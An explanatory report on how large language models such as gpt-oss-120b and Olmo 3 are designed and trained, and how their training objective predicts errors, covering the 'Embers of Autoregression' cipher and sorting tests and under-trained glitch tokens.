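# How the architecture and training of large language models help predict their failures

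## How is a large language model built and trained?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next piece. To write a reply, a chatbot program runs the network, adds one of the likely pieces to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Developers train them in stages, first on a vast body of text, then on example answers, then with rewards.

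A large language model's design and training both affect how it behaves, which makes some of its failures predictable. A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a model goes wrong, as opposed to a single bad answer. This report refers often to three of them. A model is brittle when a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different spelling or the same facts in a different order, turns a right answer into a wrong one. It leaks when its output contains text that someone meant to keep out of it, such as a private passage from the training data or the chatbot operator's confidential instructions. It is inconsistent when its answers contradict each other, whether across two runs of the same question, two wordings of it or two points in one conversation. Brittleness and inconsistency overlap, but only testing for brittleness requires knowing the right answer.

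### From a sentence to the next token

The unfinished sentence "The ferry leaves at" is enough to show how a large language model works. This example uses gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers set during training, also called parameters) OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the model's specification.

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network receives only these numbers, not the letters. Byte-pair encoding, a procedure that repeatedly merges character sequences that often occur together, produced the 201,088 entries in gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, so the ferry sentence should come to about four numbers.

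Each token's number then selects a row from a table of embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. In gpt-oss-120b, each embedding has 2,880 numbers, so the whole table has about 579 million. At this point, "leaves" has the same embedding whether the sentence is about ferries or trees.

The network revises these lists, or vectors, layer by layer. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, each with two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Each part computes a correction and adds it to the vector it received, so the vector at any point is the sum of the original embedding and all the corrections so far.

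Attention is the operation by which the network, at each token, draws on information from earlier tokens. It is also the only place where information passes from one token to another. The formula is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + mask)V

and it works as follows. The network multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices, which yields three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are simply the queries, keys and values of all tokens, stacked up. To measure how well one token's query fits another token's key, the network multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the results; QKᵀ is the table of all these scores. Here d is the length of a key, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with that length. The mask adds zero to the scores for the token itself and for earlier tokens, and minus infinity to the scores for later ones, which takes all later text out of the calculation.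 Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that each token ends up with a set of positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying by V gives the average of the values under those weights.

For example, suppose the query of "leaves" scores 16 against the key of "ferry" and 8 against its own key, and its score against the key of "The" is too low to matter. In gpt-oss-120b the keys have 64 entries, so √d is 8, and dividing by it gives scores of 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into weights of 73% and 27%. The vector for "leaves" then takes on a good deal of information from "ferry", so it can differ from the vector "leaves" would have if it meant foliage.

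A layer of gpt-oss-120b does this 64 times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own queries. To save memory, each group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values. The heads reach back only 128 tokens in every second layer. In the other layers, they cover the whole context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. This model's context window is 131,072 tokens. To represent word order, the model rotates the queries and keys by an amount that depends on each token's place in the text. OpenAI also added a trained term to the denominator of the softmax, so a head's weights can sum to much less than 1 and the head can contribute almost nothing.

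The feed-forward block, which holds most of the parameters, works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. In gpt-oss-120b the block is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token goes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Every layer has 128 experts, and a small router computes a score for each of them from the token's vector. The four experts with the highest scores process the token, and a softmax over those four scores sets the weight of each expert's output. These blocks contain 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters, but each token uses only 5.1 billion parameters, a little over 4% of the total.

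The alternative is a dense model, in which every token goes through all the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model of the Olmo 3 family, it has 32 billion parameters in 64 layers and uses vectors 5,120 numbers long. It too makes attention more efficient. Three of every four layers reach back at most 4,096 tokens, and the fourth covers the whole window.

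After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final token, "at", by a second table as large as the embedding table. This produces 201,088 logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose only three tokens were possible, "noon" with a logit of 3.0, "six" with 2.0 and "dawn" with 0.5. The softmax raises *e* to each logit, which gives 20.09, 7.39 and 1.65, and then divides each result by their total, 29.12. The resulting probabilities are 69% for "noon", 25% for "six" and 6% for "dawn".

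A sampling program outside the network then chooses the token. The simplest rule is to always take the most probable one. More often, the program divides all logits by a number called the temperature and draws a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. At temperature 0.5 the three probabilities become 88%, 12% and under 1%, and at temperature 2 they become 53%, 32% and 15%. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a share p. Ettinger and colleagues tested their finished models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. With those settings, "noon" and "six" together reach nearly 99%, so "dawn" is discarded and the program picks "noon" about 84% of the time.

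The program adds the new token to the text and repeats the process with "The ferry leaves at noon" or "The ferry leaves at six". It never revises earlier tokens, and it stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end.

### Where the text comes from

The design limits what the network can compute, and training sets the weights that determine what it does compute. OpenAI gives only an outline of its training data. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes a mostly English, text-only dataset with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, and the model card gives its size as "trillions of tokens". The Olmo team released all the data and code, along with the intermediate versions of the model. The amounts below are for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

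| Stage | What goes in | What training optimizes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics | Probability of each next token | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected web text, much synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering | The same | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, plus mid-training data | The same | 100 billion tokens |
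| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with complete answers | Probability of each token of the answer | 2.25 million examples, read twice |
| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | Margin of the better over the worse | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a way to score answers | Average reward | About 105,000 prompts |

Most of the pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 of its snapshots, which contained 252.6 billion documents. Filters removed spam and adult sites, text full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages in languages other than English. A length filter alone removed 40% of the documents. About 38.7 billion remained, two thirds of them exact copies. The team removed these, then near-copies, such as the same article under two different page headers, and finally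 passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents. That left 9.7 billion documents.

After removing accidental duplicates, the team used classifiers to sort the web text into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 grades of quality. It discarded the lowest-graded 40% and included the best text up to seven times. To choose the balance between topics, the team trained many small models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures, measured each on a set of tests and fitted a formula that predicts the scores from the mixture. Science, mathematics and software make up a much larger share of the resulting web text than of the web as a whole. The final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens is 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% program code and 0.04% Wikipedia.

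Some filters remove harmful or private content. For the PDFs, the Olmo team used two smaller language models to flag documents with government identity numbers, login details or sensitive facts about a named person. The team decided what to remove by asking whether that type of document is meant for the public. It kept conference papers that list their authors' employers, for example, but removed bank statements with the same kind of information. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs. OpenAI also filtered harmful content from its pretraining data, especially hazardous biological knowledge.

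### Pretraining and its loss

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token. The training program joins the documents end to end and cuts them into sequences, of 8,192 tokens in the case of Olmo 3. The network processes a whole sequence at once and gives, at every position, a probability for the token that actually follows. Because of the mask it has no access to that token while doing so. The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of this probability,

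−log p(next token | all tokens before it)

and training minimizes its average over the data.

Say a training document reads "The ferry leaves at six". The correct token is the one that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data. With the probabilities from above, the model gave "six" 25.4%, so the loss is −log 0.254, or 1.37. The loss would have been 0.37 if the document had said "noon" and 2.87 if it had said "dawn". A model that put 100% on the right token would have a loss of zero. The training program then works out, for every weight in the network, which way a small change would lower the loss, and makes that change. For the logits, the direction is easy to compute by hand. The correct token's logit goes up in proportion to the probability it lacked, here 0.75 for "six", and every other logit goes down in proportion to its own probability, 0.69 for "noon" and 0.06 for "dawn".

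For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the program changed the weights about 656,000 times over 5.5 trillion tokens, averaging over about 8.4 million tokens before each change. This took about 44 days, most of them on 1,024 graphics processors. Base-model training used over 90% of the whole project's computing power.

The next stage, mid-training, has no settled place in older accounts of the subject. It keeps the same loss but switches to a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) already describes a specialized data mix for the last phase of pretraining in the previous Olmo generation. In Olmo 3, mathematics and code make up about 39% of the mid-training mix, and more than half of its tokens are synthetic, mostly written or rewritten by other language models. The mix also contains instructions with answers (6%) and worked reasoning (8%). Olmo 3's base model,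 the model before it is made into an assistant, has therefore already been trained on many assistant-style exchanges.

The stage has a large effect. The team ran it twice on the 32-billion-parameter model, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the weights of the two results. The model's average score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 on a group of mathematics tests and from 29.8 to 39.7 on code, with under 4% as many tokens as in pretraining.

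Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so many developers leave it until late in training. Ettinger and colleagues extended the context window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens in a separate stage, again with next-token prediction. About a third of the data for this stage consisted of long PDFs, some with synthetic exercises inserted, such as questions about how often a word occurs in the passage. The other two thirds repeated the mid-training mix to preserve performance on short texts.

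### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing a list of exam exercises. All training after the base model is called post-training. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example prompts paired with the desired answers. The loss is still the negative log probability of each token, but developers usually compute it only over the answer, so SFT trains the model to write answers but not prompts.

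For Olmo 3 Think, roughly 38% of the 2.25 million examples are mathematics and 30% are code. Safety prompts make up about 4%, and 290 examples concern the model's own identity. The answers in the examples include a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. People wrote very few of these answers. Two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, produced most of them, so at this stage the model learns mainly by imitating other models. Programs discarded answers that were incomplete or repetitive, or that named another developer. They also discarded wrong answers where they could check them, for example by running code against test cases.

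Unlike SFT, which can only show the model good answers, the next family of methods compares answers with each other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The language model then writes answers, and training raises the probability of those with high scores. Training usually also penalizes the language model for drifting away from its starting version.

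Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets by without the reward model. It trains on the pairs themselves and minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse)) ] )

where π(better) is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer, π₀ is the same quantity for a frozen copy from before the stage, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the model shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one, relative to where it began.

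Olmo 3 uses DPO and has no classic RLHF stage. Although DPO is a form of preference training, people did not choose between the two answers in the model's reasoning pairs. Ettinger and colleagues took the better answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model reasons better. In an experiment on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the SFT model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT on the better answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the answers were no longer good enough to imitate, since the model had already trained on better ones, but that the difference between good and bad answers still carried information.

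In the last stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own attempts at tasks whose results a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known solution and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, it runs test cases, and for an instruction such as a word limit, it checks whether the text complies. About a fifth of the Olmo 3 Think prompts are general chat, which no simple program can check, so another language model scores each answer between 0 and 1.

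For each prompt, the model first writes a group of answers, each up to 32,000 tokens long. The program then scores the answers and subtracts the group's average from each score. This difference is called the advantage. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, with a limit on how much one step can change. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even if it had nothing to do with the result. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, the advantages are zero and the program discards the group. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model, so that the weights could change more freely.

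How much a training stage adds depends heavily on the stages before it. On the 2025 questions of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, the non-reasoning version, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, scored 8.2% after SFT, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after reinforcement learning. The Think version, whose SFT data included long worked solutions, scored 66.2% after SFT alone and 72.5% after the two later stages. A further 21 days of reinforcement learning raised its score to 78.1%.

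OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss-120b in a similar order, with SFT and then large-scale reinforcement learning, to teach it to reason at length and use tools such as a web browser. OpenAI says it did not directly supervise the chain of thought, hoping the reasoning would stay useful for spotting misbehavior.

### Deployment

The weights stay fixed after training, so all of the model's information about a conversation comes from the tokens in its context window. Those tokens form a single sequence. The chat template structures it with special tokens that mark which parts come from the system, the user, a tool or the model. The sequence usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and which a chatbot's user normally does not see.

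The template of gpt-oss-120b distinguishes five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. OpenAI trained the model to prioritize instructions in that order when they conflict. The model learned this ranking from examples and rewards, as it learned its other behavior. A second set of labels separates the model's output into its chain of thought, its tool calls and the answer for the user. Software around the model determines what to display based on these labels.

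A few words in the system prompt can greatly change the model's behavior. gpt-oss-120b has three levels of reasoning effort, which the operator selects with a line such as "Reasoning: low". On the 2025 AIME questions, without tools, the same weights scored 50.4% at the low setting, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, because the model writes a longer chain of thought before answering at higher settings. OpenAI instructs developers to delete the chains of thought from earlier turns, so when a user asks the model why it said something two messages ago, the reasoning that led to that answer is missing from its input.

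## Can the training objective predict errors before a test is run?

People ask language models to sort lists, decode messages and do arithmetic, but pretraining only adjusts a model to predict the next token of a text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that this mismatch makes some errors predictable before anyone runs a test. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) They call their method the teleological approach, from *telos*, Greek for "goal". The tester uses a system's training task, training distribution (the kinds of examples in the data) and architecture to work out what problem the system developed to solve. For a large language model, these are next-token prediction, internet text and a transformer.

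Biologists reason in a similar way. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds and has to find them months later, so biologists would expect it to have better spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried seeds. Experiments on the two birds support this.

Most tests of language models start instead from an ability that someone wants the model to have. To check whether a model can decode a cipher, a tester would normally encode some ordinary sentences and count the right answers. Hardly anyone would think to include strange sentences, so the test would miss a weakness that appears only with them.

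### Three predictions from Bayes' rule

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Each encoded message has exactly one correct decoding, so it should make no difference whether the decoded sentence is common or bizarre.

To see why it might, treat the model as a system that looks for the most probable output given an input. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to a product:

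P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well the coded message fits a candidate answer. The prior, P(output), is the probability of that answer as a piece of text, regardless of the message. For a perfect decoder, the likelihood is zero for every answer but the right one, so the prior has no effect. But a trained network's estimates are never perfect, so several candidates keep some likelihood, and the prior affects which of them ranks highest.

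One of the test messages decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 answered "own". Suppose the network's likelihood is 0.9 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own", and that "own" is a thousand times more probable at the end of this sentence. Multiplying each likelihood by the word's relative probability gives 0.9 for "owl" and 10 for "own", so "own" gets 92% of the probability even though the likelihood based on the letters is ninety times higher for "owl".

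*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies McCoy and colleagues' argument as a computational-level analysis, which describes the problem a system solves but not how the system solves it. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a network computes the two factors separately.

Three predictions follow:

- **Output probability.** Accuracy is higher when the correct answer is probable text.
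- **Task probability.** Accuracy is higher on tasks that are common in the training data, because a rare task gives the network too few examples for a good estimate of the likelihood.
- **Input probability.** Accuracy is sometimes higher when the input is probable text. This effect should be weaker, since networks usually cope with new inputs that resemble old ones, whereas they are nearly always somewhat uncertain about the output.

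These are all comparisons. A model may well be able to do the harder item, especially with a better prompt.

### What the 2023 tests found

McCoy and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eleven tasks, most of which a short program could do without error. For the tasks involving sentences, the team took 100 sentences from a news site and made two less probable versions of each, using an older model, GPT-2, to measure probability. They first replaced some of the words, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the result to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". The replacement words had as many letters and tokens as the originals, so that tokenization, a separate source of error, could not explain the results. To estimate how common each task is, the team searched C4, a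 public collection of web text, because OpenAI had not released the models' training data.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy. Pig Latin is a word game that moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay".

| What differs | Task | Probable or common version | Improbable or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decode a message with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
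| Output | Turn Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Output | Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |
| Task | Decode a shift of 13, or a shift of 2 | 51% | 2% |
| Task | Join the first letters, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Input | Encode a message with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Give a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

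Output and task probability had large effects on most tasks. Input probability mattered much less, as predicted. It made no significant difference to GPT-4 on reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms, and when the two models counted words or characters, two of the four results went slightly in the wrong direction. Input probability did matter for birthdays, because nobody can work out a date from a name. The date has to have been in the training data, and web text mentions some people far more often than others.

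### A matched pair

A matched pair is two test items that agree in everything likely to affect accuracy except the suspected cause. In the study's clearest pair, both items multiply 328 by a fraction and add a whole number. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when the fraction was 9/5 and the number added was 32. When the fraction was 7/5 and the number added was 31, the correct answer was 490.2, but GPT-4 gave 457.6, which is less than the product of 459.2 before the addition.

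Both functions multiply the same input by a fraction and then add a number, and the second is no harder to work out by hand. But the first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web text is full of worked examples, while the second has no particular use. Across all the inputs, GPT-4 scored 33% on the common function and 0% on the rare one. A tester who tried only the rare function might have concluded that GPT-4 couldn't multiply by fractions at all, while testing only the common function would have missed the failure on the rare one.

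When both functions get the same input, their answers differ, so the gap in accuracy could arise if 622.4 is a more common number than 490.2. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran the test again with inputs chosen so that both functions had the same answers. GPT-4 scored 44% on the common function and 0% on the rare one, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%. Each version of the test leaves either the inputs or the outputs unmatched, but the gap appears in both.

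The pair doesn't show how frequency leads to accuracy. GPT-4 may have learned the conversion as a procedure, or it may have stored many pairs of temperatures. To distinguish these explanations, the team tested inputs above 500, which people rarely convert. Accuracy rose when the prompt mentioned that the task was a temperature conversion, which suggests a procedure that the right context makes easier to use, but the team could not rule out stored pairs. Accuracy also rose, though less, when they instead added an uninformative sentence saying that the task was to return an answer based on an input. The theory predicts a general sensitivity to wording, but not that particular result.

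### More than "hard tasks are hard"

Nobody needs a theory to predict that models do worse on harder tasks. The argument is useful only where it predicts something else.

When the messages were ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 82% of those with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain why accuracy was so much lower for 2 than for both 1 and 3, but how often each shift appears in text can, because tutorials use a shift of 1 as the simplest example and a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it.

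A shift of 13 is an even better test because encoding and decoding are the same operation, as the shift goes halfway round the alphabet. Yet GPT-4 scored 51% when it turned gibberish into ordinary sentences and 21% when it did the reverse.

GPT-4 was much worse at sorting in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order, which comes up about 150 times as often in C4. Sorting numbers serves as a control, because ascending and descending order come up about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. If sorting in reverse were hard in itself, GPT-4 should have done much worse on descending numbers too.

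The theory also predicts what the wrong answers will look like. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of their ordinary sentences to a similar but implausible one, and both models produced the original sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "their names were chanted for security reasons" as "their names were changed for security reasons". With rare shifts, the likelihood estimates are close to useless, so the prior alone should determine the output. GPT-4 decoded one such message as "To be or not to be, that is the question", when the message was about a professor who founded a university and a newspaper.

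Other results fit the predictions less well. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, because online forums use it to hide spoilers, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that its training data may have contained a different mix of documents. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. GPT-4 also put words such as "decryption" into its answers when the message had nothing to do with ciphers. The wording of the instructions made these otherwise improbable words more likely, which the prior alone does not explain.

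Difficulty also affects accuracy. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode single words written in a shift cipher, one letter at a time, writing out each step. Accuracy generally fell as a shift required more steps, counted in whichever direction was shorter, but it jumped at 13, the shift that requires the most steps. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% when only the probability of the answer changed. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent puzzle with numbers instead of letters, so the cipher errors did not occur because it was unable to do the steps. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

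### Later models

The original study covered only two models, both from the same company. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped…*, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Most of the effects held up, with some exceptions. Output probability did not significantly affect Claude 3's performance on acronyms. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, although it too was better with a shift of 13. Llama 3 did better on the Celsius function, but not significantly. Gemini 1.0 decoded no messages at all, so its cipher results are not evidence for or against the effects.

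Reasoning models are a harder test of the theory, because their developers also train them to reach correct answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version from September 2024. Output probability still strongly affected its accuracy. On ciphers, o1 scored 47% when the answers were least probable and 92% when they were most probable.

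Task probability at first seemed to matter much less, because o1 scored about the same on the common and rare task in each of five pairs. But many of these scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting task, every word began with *i*, so the first letter no longer helped. o1 was clearly better at sorting these words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. In the cipher task, it did equally well with shifts of 13 (the common one) and 12 on ordinary sentences, but better with 13 on improbable sentences.

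The length of o1's hidden chain of thought gave a second measure. o1 got 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter ones right, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter ones. It also used more tokens on the rare cipher than on the common one. For the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts were almost identical. So a model may sometimes be as accurate on a rare task as on a common one because it uses more tokens.

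Searches of recent preprints found no replication of these matched tests on models from 2025 or 2026, so the newest controlled result is about two years old. The percentages may not hold for current models.

Two more recent papers report errors that fit the theory, but neither includes a matched comparison. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode the nonsense string "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The right answer is "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o worked through the letters correctly but then wrote "ranker zlmqwe", turning the first word into English. The theory predicts this kind of error, but a single case is weak evidence. *CipherBank* (2025) reports frequent errors on names in two of its ciphers, which also fits the theory because names are hard to guess from context.

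A replication would also need harder items. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a high reasoning setting, and the two Claude models made no errors with either setting. A task this easy can't show what makes errors more likely. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) has small versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 guess which of 26 shifts produced a random string. All shifts are equally plausible, so a steady preference for some of them must come from the model's prior. This design can reveal a prior at any level of ability, but it can't measure the prior's effect on accuracy because there are no right answers.

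### What the argument leaves out

The three predictions come almost entirely from the training task and the data. Architecture is one of the three parts of the approach, but here it contributes only the fact that a neural network learns statistics. The predictions don't depend on attention or the size of the context window. McCoy and colleagues accept that other training objectives could have the same effects. Any system that models text would probably be sensitive to how probable a text is, so the experiments don't show that next-token prediction in particular is the cause.

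McCoy and colleagues also left out post-training, which is a larger gap. They supposed that pretraining does more to shape a model because it lasts much longer. Pretraining does last much longer, as Olmo 3 illustrates, but the length of a stage is a poor guide to its effect. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the Olmo Instruct model's score on a mathematics contest, and training o1 for reasoning brought large gains on the rare tasks that earlier models had failed. McCoy and colleagues conclude from the o1 results that a full analysis has to cover every kind of training a system has had. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) take this wider view in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, tracing models' cognitive biases to pretraining data, to features of the transformer such as its mask, and to RLHF, which fits models to biased human judgments.

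Another objection is that tools remove the problem. A model that can write and run a short program should decode every shift equally well. McCoy and colleagues informally observed that a version of GPT-4 with code execution did much better on their tasks. They take this as support for their view, since they would expect Python to be good at such tasks and next-token prediction to be bad at them. But they also hold that a gap in any one setting supports their claims, even if it vanishes in others. That standard is too easy to meet. Someone deploying a model needs to know whether the gap exists with the tools and reasoning setting the model will have, and can find out only by running the matched pair under those conditions.

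Even with a tool available, a model relies on next-token prediction to call the tool, copy the message into a program and report the result. An improbable message could cause an error at any of these steps. Prabhakar and colleagues report that copying errors were rare in the strong models they chose, so the risk of miscopying a short message is probably small.

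## Why do spelling, counting and rare strings cause errors?

McCoy and colleagues gave their test sentences equal numbers of tokens because tokenization can cause errors of its own. A language model receives token numbers, not letters, and its developers fix the vocabulary before training begins. Some tokens may therefore hardly ever occur in the training text, so the model won't learn what they mean. Questions about letters or digits should also be hard, because they concern parts of the input that the model doesn't receive. The prediction about rare tokens has held up well, but the one about letters and digits has held up only in part.

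### How letters become tokens

Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters (strictly, from bytes, the units in which computers store text) and finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample. It merges that pair into a new token, adds the token to the vocabulary and repeats the search. Suppose the whole sample is "sea seat seal tea team".

1. The most common pair is "e" and "a", which occurs five times, so "ea" becomes a token.
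2. Now "s" and "ea" occur together three times, which gives "sea".
3. Next come "t" and "ea", with two occurrences, which gives "tea".

If the merging stops here, the vocabulary has nine entries. The letters s, e, a, t, l and m are numbered 1 to 6, and the tokens "ea", "sea" and "tea" are numbered 7 to 9. The tokenizer splits new words by applying the same merges in the same order. "steam" becomes "s", "tea" and "m", so the network receives 1, 9, 6, and the number 9 doesn't indicate that the token contains an "e".

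In real vocabularies, the split also depends on what surrounds a word. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", but with an apostrophe in front, the pieces are "'s", "tr", "aw" and "berry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing the word, with different capitals, spaces and punctuation. Together they use 22 different tokens, and the network has to learn how each token is spelled.

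Models learn much about how their tokens are spelled from text. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, showed four models three examples of spelled-out words and then asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of them correctly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9%. To find out where the network holds this information, Hiraoka and Inui trained small classifiers to predict a letter from a token's embedding. For the three models with large vocabularies, the classifiers got the first letter right more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later letter. Classifiers that used the later layers did far better. The network therefore seems to reconstruct most of a spelling as it writes it, when it can also use the letters already written. That may be why a model can spell a word correctly and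 still fail to name its fifth letter.

### Tokens the model never learned

The small vocabulary above contains a useless entry, token 7 ("ea"). After the third merge, every "ea" in the sample is part of "sea" or "tea", so a model trained on the same text would never encounter token 7. Real vocabularies contain many such leftovers. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary includes " TheNitrome", a fragment of the longer token " TheNitromeFan", which comes from a username.

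Errors also arise when a tokenizer is built from different text than the model is trained on. Developers often fit the tokenizer to a smaller collection than the model's training data, or reuse a tokenizer from another project. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text but missing from the model's training data gets a token that the model never learns to use. Tokens that rarely or never occur in training are called under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens. When one appears in a prompt, the model may produce garbled text or answer about something unrelated.

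Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic way to find these tokens. (The title refers to " SolidGoldMagikarp", the most notorious of them.) They first turn each token into text and tokenize that text again. If this doesn't return the original token, ordinary text can never produce it, and they set it aside.

They then rank the remaining tokens using the model's weights. The simplest indicator is the norm of a token's input embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. A token that occurs in the training text gets updates that counteract this shrinking, but a token that never occurs does not, so its embedding shrinks towards zero.

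This doesn't work for models that use the same table for input embeddings and output logits, because training then changes every row at every step. As in the ferry example, each step lowers the logits of all the tokens that were not the correct one. For tokens that are never correct, these changes all push in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo therefore average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference vector u. For each token's vector v they compute the cosine distance

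1 − (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. With v = (3, 4) and u = (4, 3), for example, it is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. A token this close to the reference would be a strong suspect.

In the last step, Land and Bartolo test the top 2% of suspects with prompts that should make the model repeat the token. The model gives an ordinary token a high probability on these prompts. They count a suspect as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

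Land and Bartolo could check the method on OLMo 1.7, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, because its training data is public. The indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data, from the rarest tokens to the most common. Land and Bartolo also ran the repetition test on nearly the whole vocabulary. Of the 191 tokens that failed, 175 were among the 2% ranked most suspect.

Every model examined had under-trained tokens, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. Some models fell outside this range. Qwen1.5 32B, whose large vocabulary is built on an OpenAI tokenizer, had 2,450 confirmed cases, or 1.6%.

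Comparisons between models with the same tokenizer support the mismatch explanation. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B used the same dataset for the tokenizer and the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens. OLMo 1.7 uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it had more than 170. A token can come from very little text. Land and Bartolo used the public tokenizer data of StarCoder2, a programming model, to trace several long junk tokens to a single document that demonstrated variable names in Java.

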